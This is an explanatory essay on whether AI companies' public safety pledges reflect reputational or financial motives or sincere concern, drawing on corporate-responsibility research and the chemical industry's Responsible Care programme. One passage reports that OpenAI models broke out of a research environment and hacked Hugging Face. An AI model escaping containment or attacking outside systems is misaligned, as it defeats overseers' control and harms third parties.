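# Reputation as a motive for AI companies' public safety pledges

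## What AI companies have pledged and what a reputational motive would mean

A safety pledge is a public promise by an AI company, or by the person who leads it, to do, limit or refrain from something in order to reduce harm from AI. The firms that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, have made many such promises since 2023. They have promised to test models before release, to protect them from theft, to publish the test results and, in extreme cases, to stop. Most of the pledges are voluntary, meaning that no law required them. The firms also stand to gain or lose very large sums depending on their reputations, and observers disagree about how far the pledges express worry about AI and how far they protect that money.

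### Promises to governments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that seven companies had accepted a common list of commitments. The announcement, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), gives their names: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full list is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) and has eight items. The companies would

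1. "red-team" their models, which means attacking them in search of dangerous behaviour, with both inside and outside testers;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could run as the model;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
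6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build advanced AI to help with problems like cancer and climate change.

The eighth item required little of the companies beyond the business they were already in. The commitments about particular models were also narrow, covering only models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they applied to no product then on sale. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The text for these companies, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covered models that surpassed the signatory's own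 best, so even a company far behind the leaders would eventually have a model in scope. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). All the signatories intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

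The second large set, made at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, went further. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the text and lists the sixteen first signatories. All seven companies from the July 2023 announcement signed, as did Cohere and IBM from the September group. The seven newcomers were xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver and Samsung Electronics. Each signatory promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and publish all this before the next summit, in France. The signatories also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

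That promise is strong, but it leaves the companies a good deal of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside "input", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Its approach "may evolve" as long as it gives its reasons publicly. It may also withhold sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do commercial harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. In February 2025, the UK government added later signatories to the list in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

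The newest pledge of this kind is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement by six firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the signers and that the administration was considering whether to make the terms binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) drily reduces the terms to three: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

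### Promises companies make on their own

A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to the safeguards it says it will apply. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and has revised it since, most recently in February 2026. The policy calls for tighter security and stricter limits on use when a model reaches a given level of capability, for instance in helping someone make a biological weapon. Since December 2025, Anthropic has kept a separate document for what the law requires, including California's SB 53, and the company describes the older policy as still voluntary. Its public list of commitments also includes an international code of conduct from the G7 countries, an accord on elections, a pledge on terrorist content and several more. A company can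 have a dozen pledges at once, and there is no reason to assume one motive for all of them.

Other pledges promise resources. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated 5 July, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, saying such AI could lead to human disempowerment "or even human extinction". It dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem, spread over four years. That amount would be a shrinking share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more computing power. Fortune (2024) reported, from half a dozen sources, that the team never received the promised computing power.

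Leaders also make statements in their own names. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes people can build AI safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike a threshold in a framework, this condition depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot check. More concretely, Amodei reported in the same essay that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) posted this passage to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

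### Whose opinion has a price

AI companies need a good reputation with investors first, because building these systems takes more money than most companies earn. Anthropic and Inflection together raised more than $1.7 billion in the few months before they joined the White House initiative in July 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, tech giants join White House initiative to address AI risks* (2023). In late 2026 Anthropic was preparing its first public share sale, and its critics timed their protest to it. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), in which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announces a protest statement, opens with the coming sale.

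An AI company's reputation for safety matters to customers because a business that builds on a model inherits the model's failures. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the scientist Heidy Khlaaf says Anthropic has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself to customers.

The best evidence about staff comes from Amodei, who writes that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei regards this influence of reputation on safety practices as a good thing and has built a strategy on it, which he calls the "Race to the Top".

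Lawmakers can impose rules on an AI company, block a release or leave the company alone, and their opinion of its conduct affects which they choose. The public elects those lawmakers, but its trust also matters apart from elections. At the signing of the September accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, Open Magazine reported.

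### Reputational motive and sincere concern

A company acts from a reputational motive when it makes or keeps a pledge because it values others' opinion of it. It acts from sincere concern when it does so because the pledge may prevent harm, and it would then keep the pledge even if nobody were watching. That situation would reveal the difference between the two motives, but it rarely arises.

The July 2023 text gives three reasons for red-teaming in one sentence: it is essential for "building successful products", for public confidence in AI, and for guarding against threats to national security. The signatories didn't need to rank these reasons because testing served all three. As long as it did, nobody could tell from the companies' conduct which reason motivated them. The reasons would favor different actions only when keeping a pledge costs money and nobody would notice if it were dropped,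 or when the audience stops caring.

People who argue about pledges often confuse three questions: why a company made the pledge, why it keeps it, and whether the pledge reduces risk. In the White House text, the companies promise to protect unreleased model weights as "core intellectual property for their business", which they would want to do even if they didn't care about safety. Protecting the weights still keeps a dangerous model away from criminals. OpenAI, by contrast, gave a very grave reason for promising its team computing power, but if Fortune's sources are right, the team did not receive what was promised. Even with the computing power, the research might have failed, as OpenAI acknowledged when it announced the plan.

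A company's reasons for keeping a pledge can also differ from its reasons for making it. A founder may promise something out of fear of the technology, and successors may keep the promise because breaking it would embarrass them. Or a company may make a promise to win praise, then hire people to carry it out who believe in it and resist when management wants to drop it. This distinction has become more pressing since Axios published *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* in July 2026, because a pledge kept for the sake of reputation lasts only as long as people pay attention to it.

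### A company has no single mind

To speak of what a company wants is shorthand, because founders, safety researchers, lawyers and investors can sincerely back the same pledge for different reasons. A researcher may want a threshold because she thinks the next model could be dangerous. A lawyer may support it because a written policy will look good in court, but ask for a clause allowing revisions. An investor may prefer fewer scandals.

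The Superalignment announcement was published under the names of Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who were to lead the new team. They may have been entirely sincere, but an outsider could infer very little from that about the motives of whoever later decided how to divide the company's computing power.

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) asks whether the "sender" of such a message is the organisation, individual developers, or even the AI system. Rosenstock also warns against reading every misleading signal as deliberate deception, since a signal can drift from what its sender meant or have no particular intention behind it. Practices can spread by selection too. If companies that publish safety frameworks attract better recruits and grow faster, frameworks will become common even if no executive calculated the benefit. A workable definition of "the company's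 motive" is therefore the considerations, usually more than one, that kept the people who could block or drop the pledge from doing so.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

If motives are mixed and hidden, outsiders have to infer them from what companies say and do, and some of that is much better evidence than the rest. Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is true, so it proves little. A costly signal is an act that burdens a sincere party less than an insincere one, so outsiders can use it to tell the two apart.

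Consider someone buying a used car, who would pay $1,000 more for one she believed to be sound. Every seller can tell her that the car runs perfectly, and she learns nothing from hearing it. Now suppose a seller can offer a year of free repairs. For the owner of a sound car the repairs will cost about $200, and for the owner of a bad one about $3,000. The first gains $800 by making the offer and the second loses $2,000, so only the first makes it, and the buyer can trust the guarantee where she could not trust the words. In general the signal works when

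cost to the sincere < what being believed is worth < cost to the insincere.

The middle term is easy to forget. If the buyer would pay $5,000 more for a sound car, both owners profit from offering repairs. She can then no longer use the guarantee to tell which car is sound, even though it is as expensive as before.

Amodei's "we would stop" is cheap talk in this sense, at least until the company has to act on it. The six-week delay is a better candidate for a costly signal. He calls it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says that no incident forced it. A sincere company and an insincere one would lose the same six weeks, but the delay is easier for the sincere company to bear because it lowers the chance of the harm that company fears. Whether the delay distinguishes the two depends on the middle term, the value of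 being believed, which may be high for a company about to sell shares to the public.

Rosenstock adds that an expensive signal may be "incompatible with competitive success". A sincere company might be unable to prove its sincerity this way without falling behind its competitors, so the absence of costly signals is weak evidence of bad faith.

### Four positions

There are four competing views of the pledges. The first is that companies promise caution mainly to protect themselves, because an accident or a public backlash could destroy what investors have put in. The second is that companies talk about safety to win customers and recruits and to shape the rules in their own favour. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the protest of November 2026, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. The third is that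 the concern is sincere. Amodei and others who hold this view say that many of the people making the pledges worried about AI before there was any money in saying so (he dates his own work on its risks to 2016) and have since given up revenue because of that concern. The fourth is that enforcement matters much more than motive, because an enforceable promise will protect the public whatever the company's reasons for making it.

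## The case that pledges protect investments against bad opinion

If pledges protect investments, it is because much of an AI company's value, beyond its data centres and model weights, depends on the goodwill of customers, staff and officials. An accident or a public backlash could destroy that goodwill within weeks, and ordinary insurance doesn't cover the loss. A board that cared only about the share price would therefore have a reason to promise caution. The people who write a pledge may mean every word, but on this view the company would have made the pledge even if they didn't.

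Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, apply this reasoning to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They expect a good reputation for safety to attract staff and customers, and to limit the damage to a company if its model contributes to a large accident. They note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding all three companies, but they leave values out of their analysis, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as more money is at stake. Their work identifies a financial incentive but does not show how much of the companies' conduct it explains.

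### Goodwill as insurance

The management scholar Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, explained how goodwill could protect a company much as insurance does. He wrote about charitable gifts but extended his reasoning to other voluntary acts that serve some social good, which would include most safety pledges. In his account, a good deed leads people to think well of a company's character, and this affects how severely they punish it when something later goes wrong. Godfrey thinks the public judges companies much as criminal courts judge defendants, by considering intent as well as the act. People who already think well of the company are more likely to see an honest mistake, so fewer customers leave, regulators are milder, and shareholders lose less.

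Godfrey attaches two conditions, that the public approves of the deed and that it believes the deed is genuine. If people take the deed for an attempt to win favour, it will count against the company. His example is the telephone company AT&T, which had long donated to Planned Parenthood, an organisation that supports abortion rights. AT&T stopped in 1990 under pressure from opponents of abortion. It lost goodwill on both sides, because supporters of abortion rights could conclude that its support had never been sincere, and opponents had seen it stop only when pressed.

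Pledges are hard to interpret if a company's actions protect it from bad opinion only when they appear sincere. A company with purely financial aims then has a strong reason to appear sincere, and the most reliable way to do so for years may be to hire people who are. An outsider would therefore expect to find safety researchers with real convictions and executives who speak candidly about danger whether the company cared about safety or only about money.

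Several researchers have tested the insurance idea with event studies, which compare a company's share price around a piece of news with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market, and treat the difference as the effect of the news. Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, examined 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. Good deeds aimed at society at large gave shareholders some protection, but those aimed at the company's trading partners gave none. If the same holds for AI, a promise to protect humanity will insure a company better than a promise to give business customers a reliable model, even though customers could check the second promise far more easily.

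In *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, Minor and Morgan (2011) studied product recalls by large American companies from 1991 to 2006. They sorted the companies by two ratings, one for doing good and one for doing harm, and measured what share of its value each company gained or lost when news of the recall broke.

| Company's record at the time of the recall | Recalls | Average change in value | Standard deviation |
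|---|---|---|---|
| Did good and avoided harm | 19 | +1.10% | 2.97 |
| Avoided harm, did no notable good | 55 | −0.50% | 4.63 |
| Did harm, did no notable good | 83 | −0.90% | 5.86 |
| Did both good and harm | 27 | −2.51% | 8.97 |

Companies that did both lost the most, and Minor and Morgan conclude that investors treat such good deeds as "a fig leaf for bad behavior". The numbers are too noisy to support a firm conclusion. With only 27 recalls in the last row, its average has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, which is more than the gap between that row and the one above it. *Corporate goodness and shareholder wealth* also reports that investors welcome good deeds by companies with a poor record, which seems to contradict Minor and Morgan's conclusion. Both findings could be right, because Minor and Morgan look at the day of a later failure, not the day of the good deed. Investors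 may be glad to see a company make amends but react harshly if it then fails again.

Flammer (2013) found that environmental programmes had an insurance effect, and that over time the market had come to reward green initiatives less and punish environmental harm more. If opinion about AI changes in the same way, companies will earn less praise for caution and lose more when they are careless, which would strengthen the defensive motive for making pledges.

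None of these studies concerned AI companies. Companies with good ratings may also be better run and have milder accidents, which could explain some of what looks like forgiveness.

### What a pledge could be worth

Consider an invented company worth $500 billion. Each year it faces a 2% chance of a scandal that would cut its value by 20%, or $100 billion, so its expected loss is $2 billion a year. Suppose that a safety pledge would soften the blow very slightly, to a cut of 19%. The expected loss falls to $1.9 billion, and the pledge is worth $100 million a year. In general,

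yearly value of a pledge = value of the company × yearly chance of a scandal × reduction in the cut,

which here is $500 billion × 0.02 × 0.01.

A company that cared only about money would make any pledge that cost it less than $100 million a year, which is enough to pay for many safety researchers, outside tests and published reports. A sincere company would pay for them too, so an outsider learns little from the announcement about which kind of company made it. The sum also grows with the company's value. The same pledge would be worth only $1 million a year to a company valued at $5 billion, so an expensive pledge is better evidence of sincerity from a small company than from a large one, unless the small company expects to become large.

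The company could also spend its money on a precaution that made the scandal less likely. If the yearly chance fell from 2% to 1.9% and the cut stayed at 20%, the saving would again be $100 million. In this example, a company that cares only about money would value the precaution and an announcement that only persuades equally. It would buy whichever was cheaper, even though only the precaution benefits the public.

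The calculation changes if people might catch the company breaking its word. Suppose that a scandal involving a broken pledge would cut the value by 25%, because hypocrisy makes people angrier. The pledge is then worth making only if a scandal has less than a one in six chance of exposing such a breach. At one in six, the average cut is back to 20% and the pledge is worth nothing. A financial company would therefore prefer promises that are easy to keep or worded so that nobody can show a breach. The Seoul commitments of 2024, which leave each company to set and apply its own thresholds, would suit such a company, as well as a sincere one that did not yet know where the thresholds should lie.

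### A reputation that competitors share

A company can suffer for a competitor's accident if the public doesn't distinguish between the two. *Banks' Reputation Commons* describes an industry's reputation as an intangible commons that all its companies depend on and any of them can damage. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine companies, argues that such a reputation is more and more often a "weak link" good, meaning that the worst contributor sets the level for everybody, just as the lowest stretch of a dyke determines whether a village floods. A careful company therefore gains much more from persuading its most careless competitor to improve than from becoming more careful itself.

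A shared reputation gives companies a financial reason to make promises together, but also a reason to leave the work to others, since all of them benefit from the better reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that poor performers may join a scheme to hide among the good ones, and that members may make less effort once they have joined. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they appeared in industries that citizens and officials thought lacking in self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

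The joint AI promises made at the White House and in Seoul fit this account, and Anthropic warns investors in its share sale filing about reputational damage to the whole industry. But companies that sincerely feared an accident would also want their competitors to sign, because one careless laboratory could cause the harm they all fear. The joint promises could therefore have come from either worry.

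### Responsible Care

The best-studied precedent is Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry adopted in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls showed that people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

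The industry's main trade association, which had about 180 members, made the programme a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than a hundred management practices, but it set no target for pollution. A company had to run a waste-reduction programme, for example, but could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

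King and Lenox studied which companies joined and whether joining made them cleaner, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government each year. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because the members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

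The two researchers weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a simple count of pounds would have been misleading. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in each line of business and each year, and scored every facility by how far it was above or below that figure. They averaged the scores of each company's facilities, giving bigger ones more weight, to measure how clean the company was compared with others doing similar work.

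The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that stayed out. The shared-reputation account predicts this, since such companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. The members also polluted more than other companies in the same line of business. Companies with more to hide or more to fear from an accident would have had more use for the protection that membership offered.

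Membership did not make companies improve faster. In the simpler comparisons, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, and they warn against concluding that the programme did harm. This stricter test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and its progress sped up after 1990, but the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

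Their explanation of the failure is directly relevant to AI pledges. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish they live on. But a chemical company, they argue, suffers from its own pollution only to the extent that people think worse of the company, so a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think without reducing the pollution.

The programme later became stricter. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's response to the research, which was that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing mentions the view that Responsible Care began as a way to "head off an avalanche of regulation", but calls its development into a compulsory, audited scheme remarkable even if that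 is true. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Lenox's co-author cites a federal government report that credited their research with a direct role in the improvement. If that is right, publishing the finding that the pledge had achieved little helped make it more effective. Critics can use a company's concern for its reputation this way only if they have something to measure.

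### How far the chemical industry resembles AI

The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. Nobody keeps an inventory of AI risk like the record of toxic emissions, and the worst outcomes that the AI pledges address have never happened, so nobody can measure whether they have become less frequent. An outsider can check whether a company published a test report, but can't compare the company with 1,500 others over ten years to find out whether signing made a catastrophe less likely.

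The timing also differs. The chemical companies acted after Bhopal, when their reputation had already collapsed, while the AI companies made their first joint promises in 2023, before any AI accident on that scale. If those promises were defensive, the companies must have been guarding against accidents they foresaw. A company that takes a future accident seriously enough to prepare for the scandal already accepts much of what safety researchers believe.

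The chemical precedent may be too pessimistic a guide to AI, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced models. When an industry has few companies, each has more at stake in their shared reputation and is less able to go unnoticed. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which one earlier scholar judged highly successful. That body had fewer members to watch and a strong public regulator behind it. The leading AI companies are also few, but so far they face much weaker regulation.

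The argument about the fishermen applies only partly to AI. If advanced AI is as dangerous as some of the industry's leaders say, a disaster could reach them, their families and their shareholders, and goodwill wouldn't compensate them. An executive who believes this is more like a fisherman than a chemical manufacturer, because he wants to prevent the harm whatever anyone thinks of his company, while an executive who doesn't is in the manufacturer's position. The precedent therefore can't establish AI executives' motives, since its relevance depends on what they believe. The chemical comparison holds up better for smaller harms, such as a leak of users' data or a model that helps a fraudster, because most of the damage falls on other people.

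### Heading off regulation

A voluntary promise can also reduce the demand for a compulsory rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth 10 to the public, and that campaigning for it would take time and money worth 4. Without voluntary action, the campaign is worthwhile because it leaves the public 6 better off. If the companies adopt measures worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the 4 needed for the campaign, so nobody campaigns. The companies avoid the stricter law by conceding just enough. The public gains 7 instead of 6, so pre-empting regulation isn't always bad for the public.

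The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out a model of this kind in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), including the conditions under which everyone gains. In American data on toxic releases, they also found that companies cut their releases more where membership of conservation groups, used as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, was higher. This suggests that fear of regulation can produce real reductions as well as announcements.

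The companies' strategy works only if voluntary action changes the minds of people who would otherwise demand a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less inclined to seek strict environmental rules when they learned that companies had adopted fairly modest programmes of their own. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

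That last result could help explain why AI companies have so often made pledges jointly. However, the experiments were about environmental programmes, and people may be harder to reassure about a technology that its own makers describe as a possible threat to humanity. The record of the AI pledges is also ambiguous, because the July 2023 commitments were to last only until regulation arrived. A company could have signed them because it wanted regulation and meant to behave well in the meantime, or because it hoped regulation would never come. California later passed SB 53 despite the pledges, so if the companies aimed to pre-empt regulation, they did not wholly succeed there.

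### From ethics washing to safetywashing

Critics were accusing technology companies of this sort of behaviour before "safety" became the usual word. They called it "ethics washing", after "greenwashing", which means making a business look kinder to the environment than it is. A company engages in ethics washing when it uses ethics to improve its reputation but does not let ethics constrain what it does. It publishes statements of principle but acts according to its product plans, release dates and partnerships. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) reviews the literature on the practice. Some of the scholars it cites describe corporate talk of responsibility as an undemanding substitute for accountability. Others have found that employees in charge of ethics turn moral questions into matters of process.

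Wilfley and colleagues then examined how OpenAI itself had used such words between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from the company's website and 180 research publications that OpenAI staff had written or co-written. They used software to count how often 75 concepts appeared each year, treating "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one concept, for example. They also read the texts that mentioned ethics to see how the word was used.

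Wilfley and colleagues found "ethics" or a related word in only 16 of OpenAI's web articles (3.8%), and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose former job title at Uber included the word. The share was higher in research publications, at 17.2%. On the website, "safe" and related words rose from 64 uses in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024, when "ethics" and related words appeared seven times. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into the narrower language of safety and risk, which sidelines questions about justice and society, and they call this significant ethics washing.

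The counts support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They show which words OpenAI preferred, but washing is a gap between words and conduct, which the study did not measure. The totals are also not adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so they would rise if it published more. The jump in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT, which gave the company both a huge public audience to reassure and a widely used product with real safety problems to discuss. A company could also care a great deal about catastrophic accidents while rarely mentioning ethics. To sustain the defensive charge against OpenAI, critics need evidence of what the company did with its safety pledges.

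Researchers can measure part of the gap in the case of "safetywashing", which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define in *Safetywashing* as presenting improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety. They used standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to give several dozen models a single score each for general ability, then checked how closely those scores tracked results on tests that people regard as measuring safety. Among chat models, the general ability score had a 78.7% correlation with results on MT-Bench, a common test of whether a model's answers suit human preferences. Tests of general ability correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so this supposed safety test measured much the same thing as those tests.

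A company that promises to spend money on alignment, meaning research on making models do what people intend, may be able to keep its promise with work that mainly makes the product better. The pledge then costs it almost nothing, and a company that cared only about money would make it even if the goodwill were worth far less than $100 million. Delaney and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which began as a safety technique and also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their makers. This overlap doesn't show bad faith, since researchers who care about safety will naturally be pleased when their work is useful. But it makes the amount a company says it spends on safety a poor guide to what the company has given up.

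### Why companies don't simply deny the danger

One objection to the defensive account is that industries with profits to protect have often denied risks instead of acknowledging them. Tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Baum's *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) argued that AI companies could do the same with the risks of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). He thought the strategy would probably work, because the subject is so uncertain and there are plenty of honest sceptics to quote, though he judged that most of the scepticism at the time was still honest debate. If denial would work, a company that publicly accepts the risk seems to be acting against its financial interest, which makes sincerity the simpler explanation.

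A company may prefer pledges to denying a danger partly because denial protects it poorly if an accident happens. In Godfrey's account, people punish a guilty mind, and a company that had mocked the danger for years would look very guilty. Denial reduces the pressure for regulation now but makes the eventual scandal worse. Which effect matters more depends on how likely the company thinks an accident is. A tobacco company's customers fell ill slowly and one at a time, so it could dispute the cause of each death for years. An AI company that expects a sudden and conspicuous failure has more reason to put its precautions on record beforehand.

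Denial would also be unusually damaging for some of these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI for years. If either now called the danger imaginary, it would offend many of the researchers it needs and remind everyone else of its earlier warnings. Companies can also use different strategies for different questions. The chemical industry produced Responsible Care, yet Baum counts industrial chemicals among the subjects on which companies have promoted doubt for political ends. A company can accept that its industry is dangerous in general and still dispute each particular complaint about its own products.

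These replies explain why a company motivated only by money might admit that AI carries risks and promise to manage them, but they explain much less well why its leaders would volunteer that the technology might kill everyone. A company seeking only protection would want to sound responsible without causing alarm. Warnings of extinction alarm the public and invite the strict laws that pledges are supposed to pre-empt, so either the leaders believe the warnings or the company benefits from them in some way other than protection.

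## The case that safety talk sells the product and shapes the rules

Some critics think AI companies' leaders warn about extinction because the warnings bring in money and influence. In one version of the argument, talk of danger advertises how powerful a product is, and a reputation for caution then attracts customers, staff and capital. In another, the companies want worried lawmakers to write rules that hurt their competitors. Critics have made both charges mostly against Anthropic, which has tied its reputation to safety more closely than OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI has.

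### Warnings as advertisements

When Anthropic presented its Mythos model in April 2026, it warned that the model could get past sophisticated computer security better than people can. The warning alarmed governments and companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using fear to market the model, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

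A company that warns that its model can break into a bank's network is also telling customers that the model is very good at finding flaws in software, and plenty of firms would pay for a tool that finds the flaws in their own. The warning may also persuade people better than a boast would, because companies rarely criticize their own products.

Some safety warnings promote a product better than others. Customers may want a model that is dangerously good at hacking, but they are unlikely to want one that might escape human control. Warnings of extinction could still appeal to investors, who may reason that a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity will make a lot of money before it does so.

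Altman's own company issued a similar warning four months later. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that OpenAI judged its unreleased Astra model to pose "critical" cybersecurity risks under its safety framework. The company also disclosed that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By Altman's reasoning, the Astra warning was advertising too. But any company that honestly ranks its models by how dangerous they are will issue warnings that make them sound impressive, so a warning's promotional value is weak evidence of why the company gave it.

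One of Anthropic's harshest critics offers some evidence against the advertising theory. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes as So8res (2026), complains that Amodei dodged a question in a television interview in September. Anderson Cooper had asked him whether he believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If Amodei were using fear of extinction to sell shares, he would probably not have played it down on television two months before the sale.

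### The MisAnthropic Statement

The fullest version of the branding charge is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and its introduction accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety "to advance its commercial and political ambitions". The signatories urge people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than a thousand people had signed by 24 November.

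The signatories range from Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They also include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. Some have their own AI businesses, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the signatories disagree "on almost everything" but all fear a company that has persuaded itself that everyone will be better off if it dominates. A company that believes this isn't lying and may be sincerely concerned about safety, so this complaint differs from the charge that Anthropic uses safety as a sales pitch. People could have signed with either complaint in mind.

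According to Constantin, the organisers accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. They also say that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

The February change is some evidence against the idea that a safety brand sells, since weakening the policy should then have been bad for business. Heidy Khlaaf, the scientist who accused Anthropic of marketing a "veneer of safety", thinks the company is discarding the veneer because it no longer serves its interests. She called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business", AI Now Institute reports. Yet the signatories believed in November that Anthropic was still courting investors with its safety brand. Both could be right if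 customers and investors want different things. Otherwise, critics are using the same motive to explain both the brand and its abandonment, and it's hard to see what Anthropic could do that would be evidence against their explanation.

In September, a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Before ringing the Nasdaq opening bell on 19 November, Amodei spoke of the company's "obsession with safety" and promised, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A cynical company could have made the same statements that morning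 just as easily.

### Rules that burden rivals

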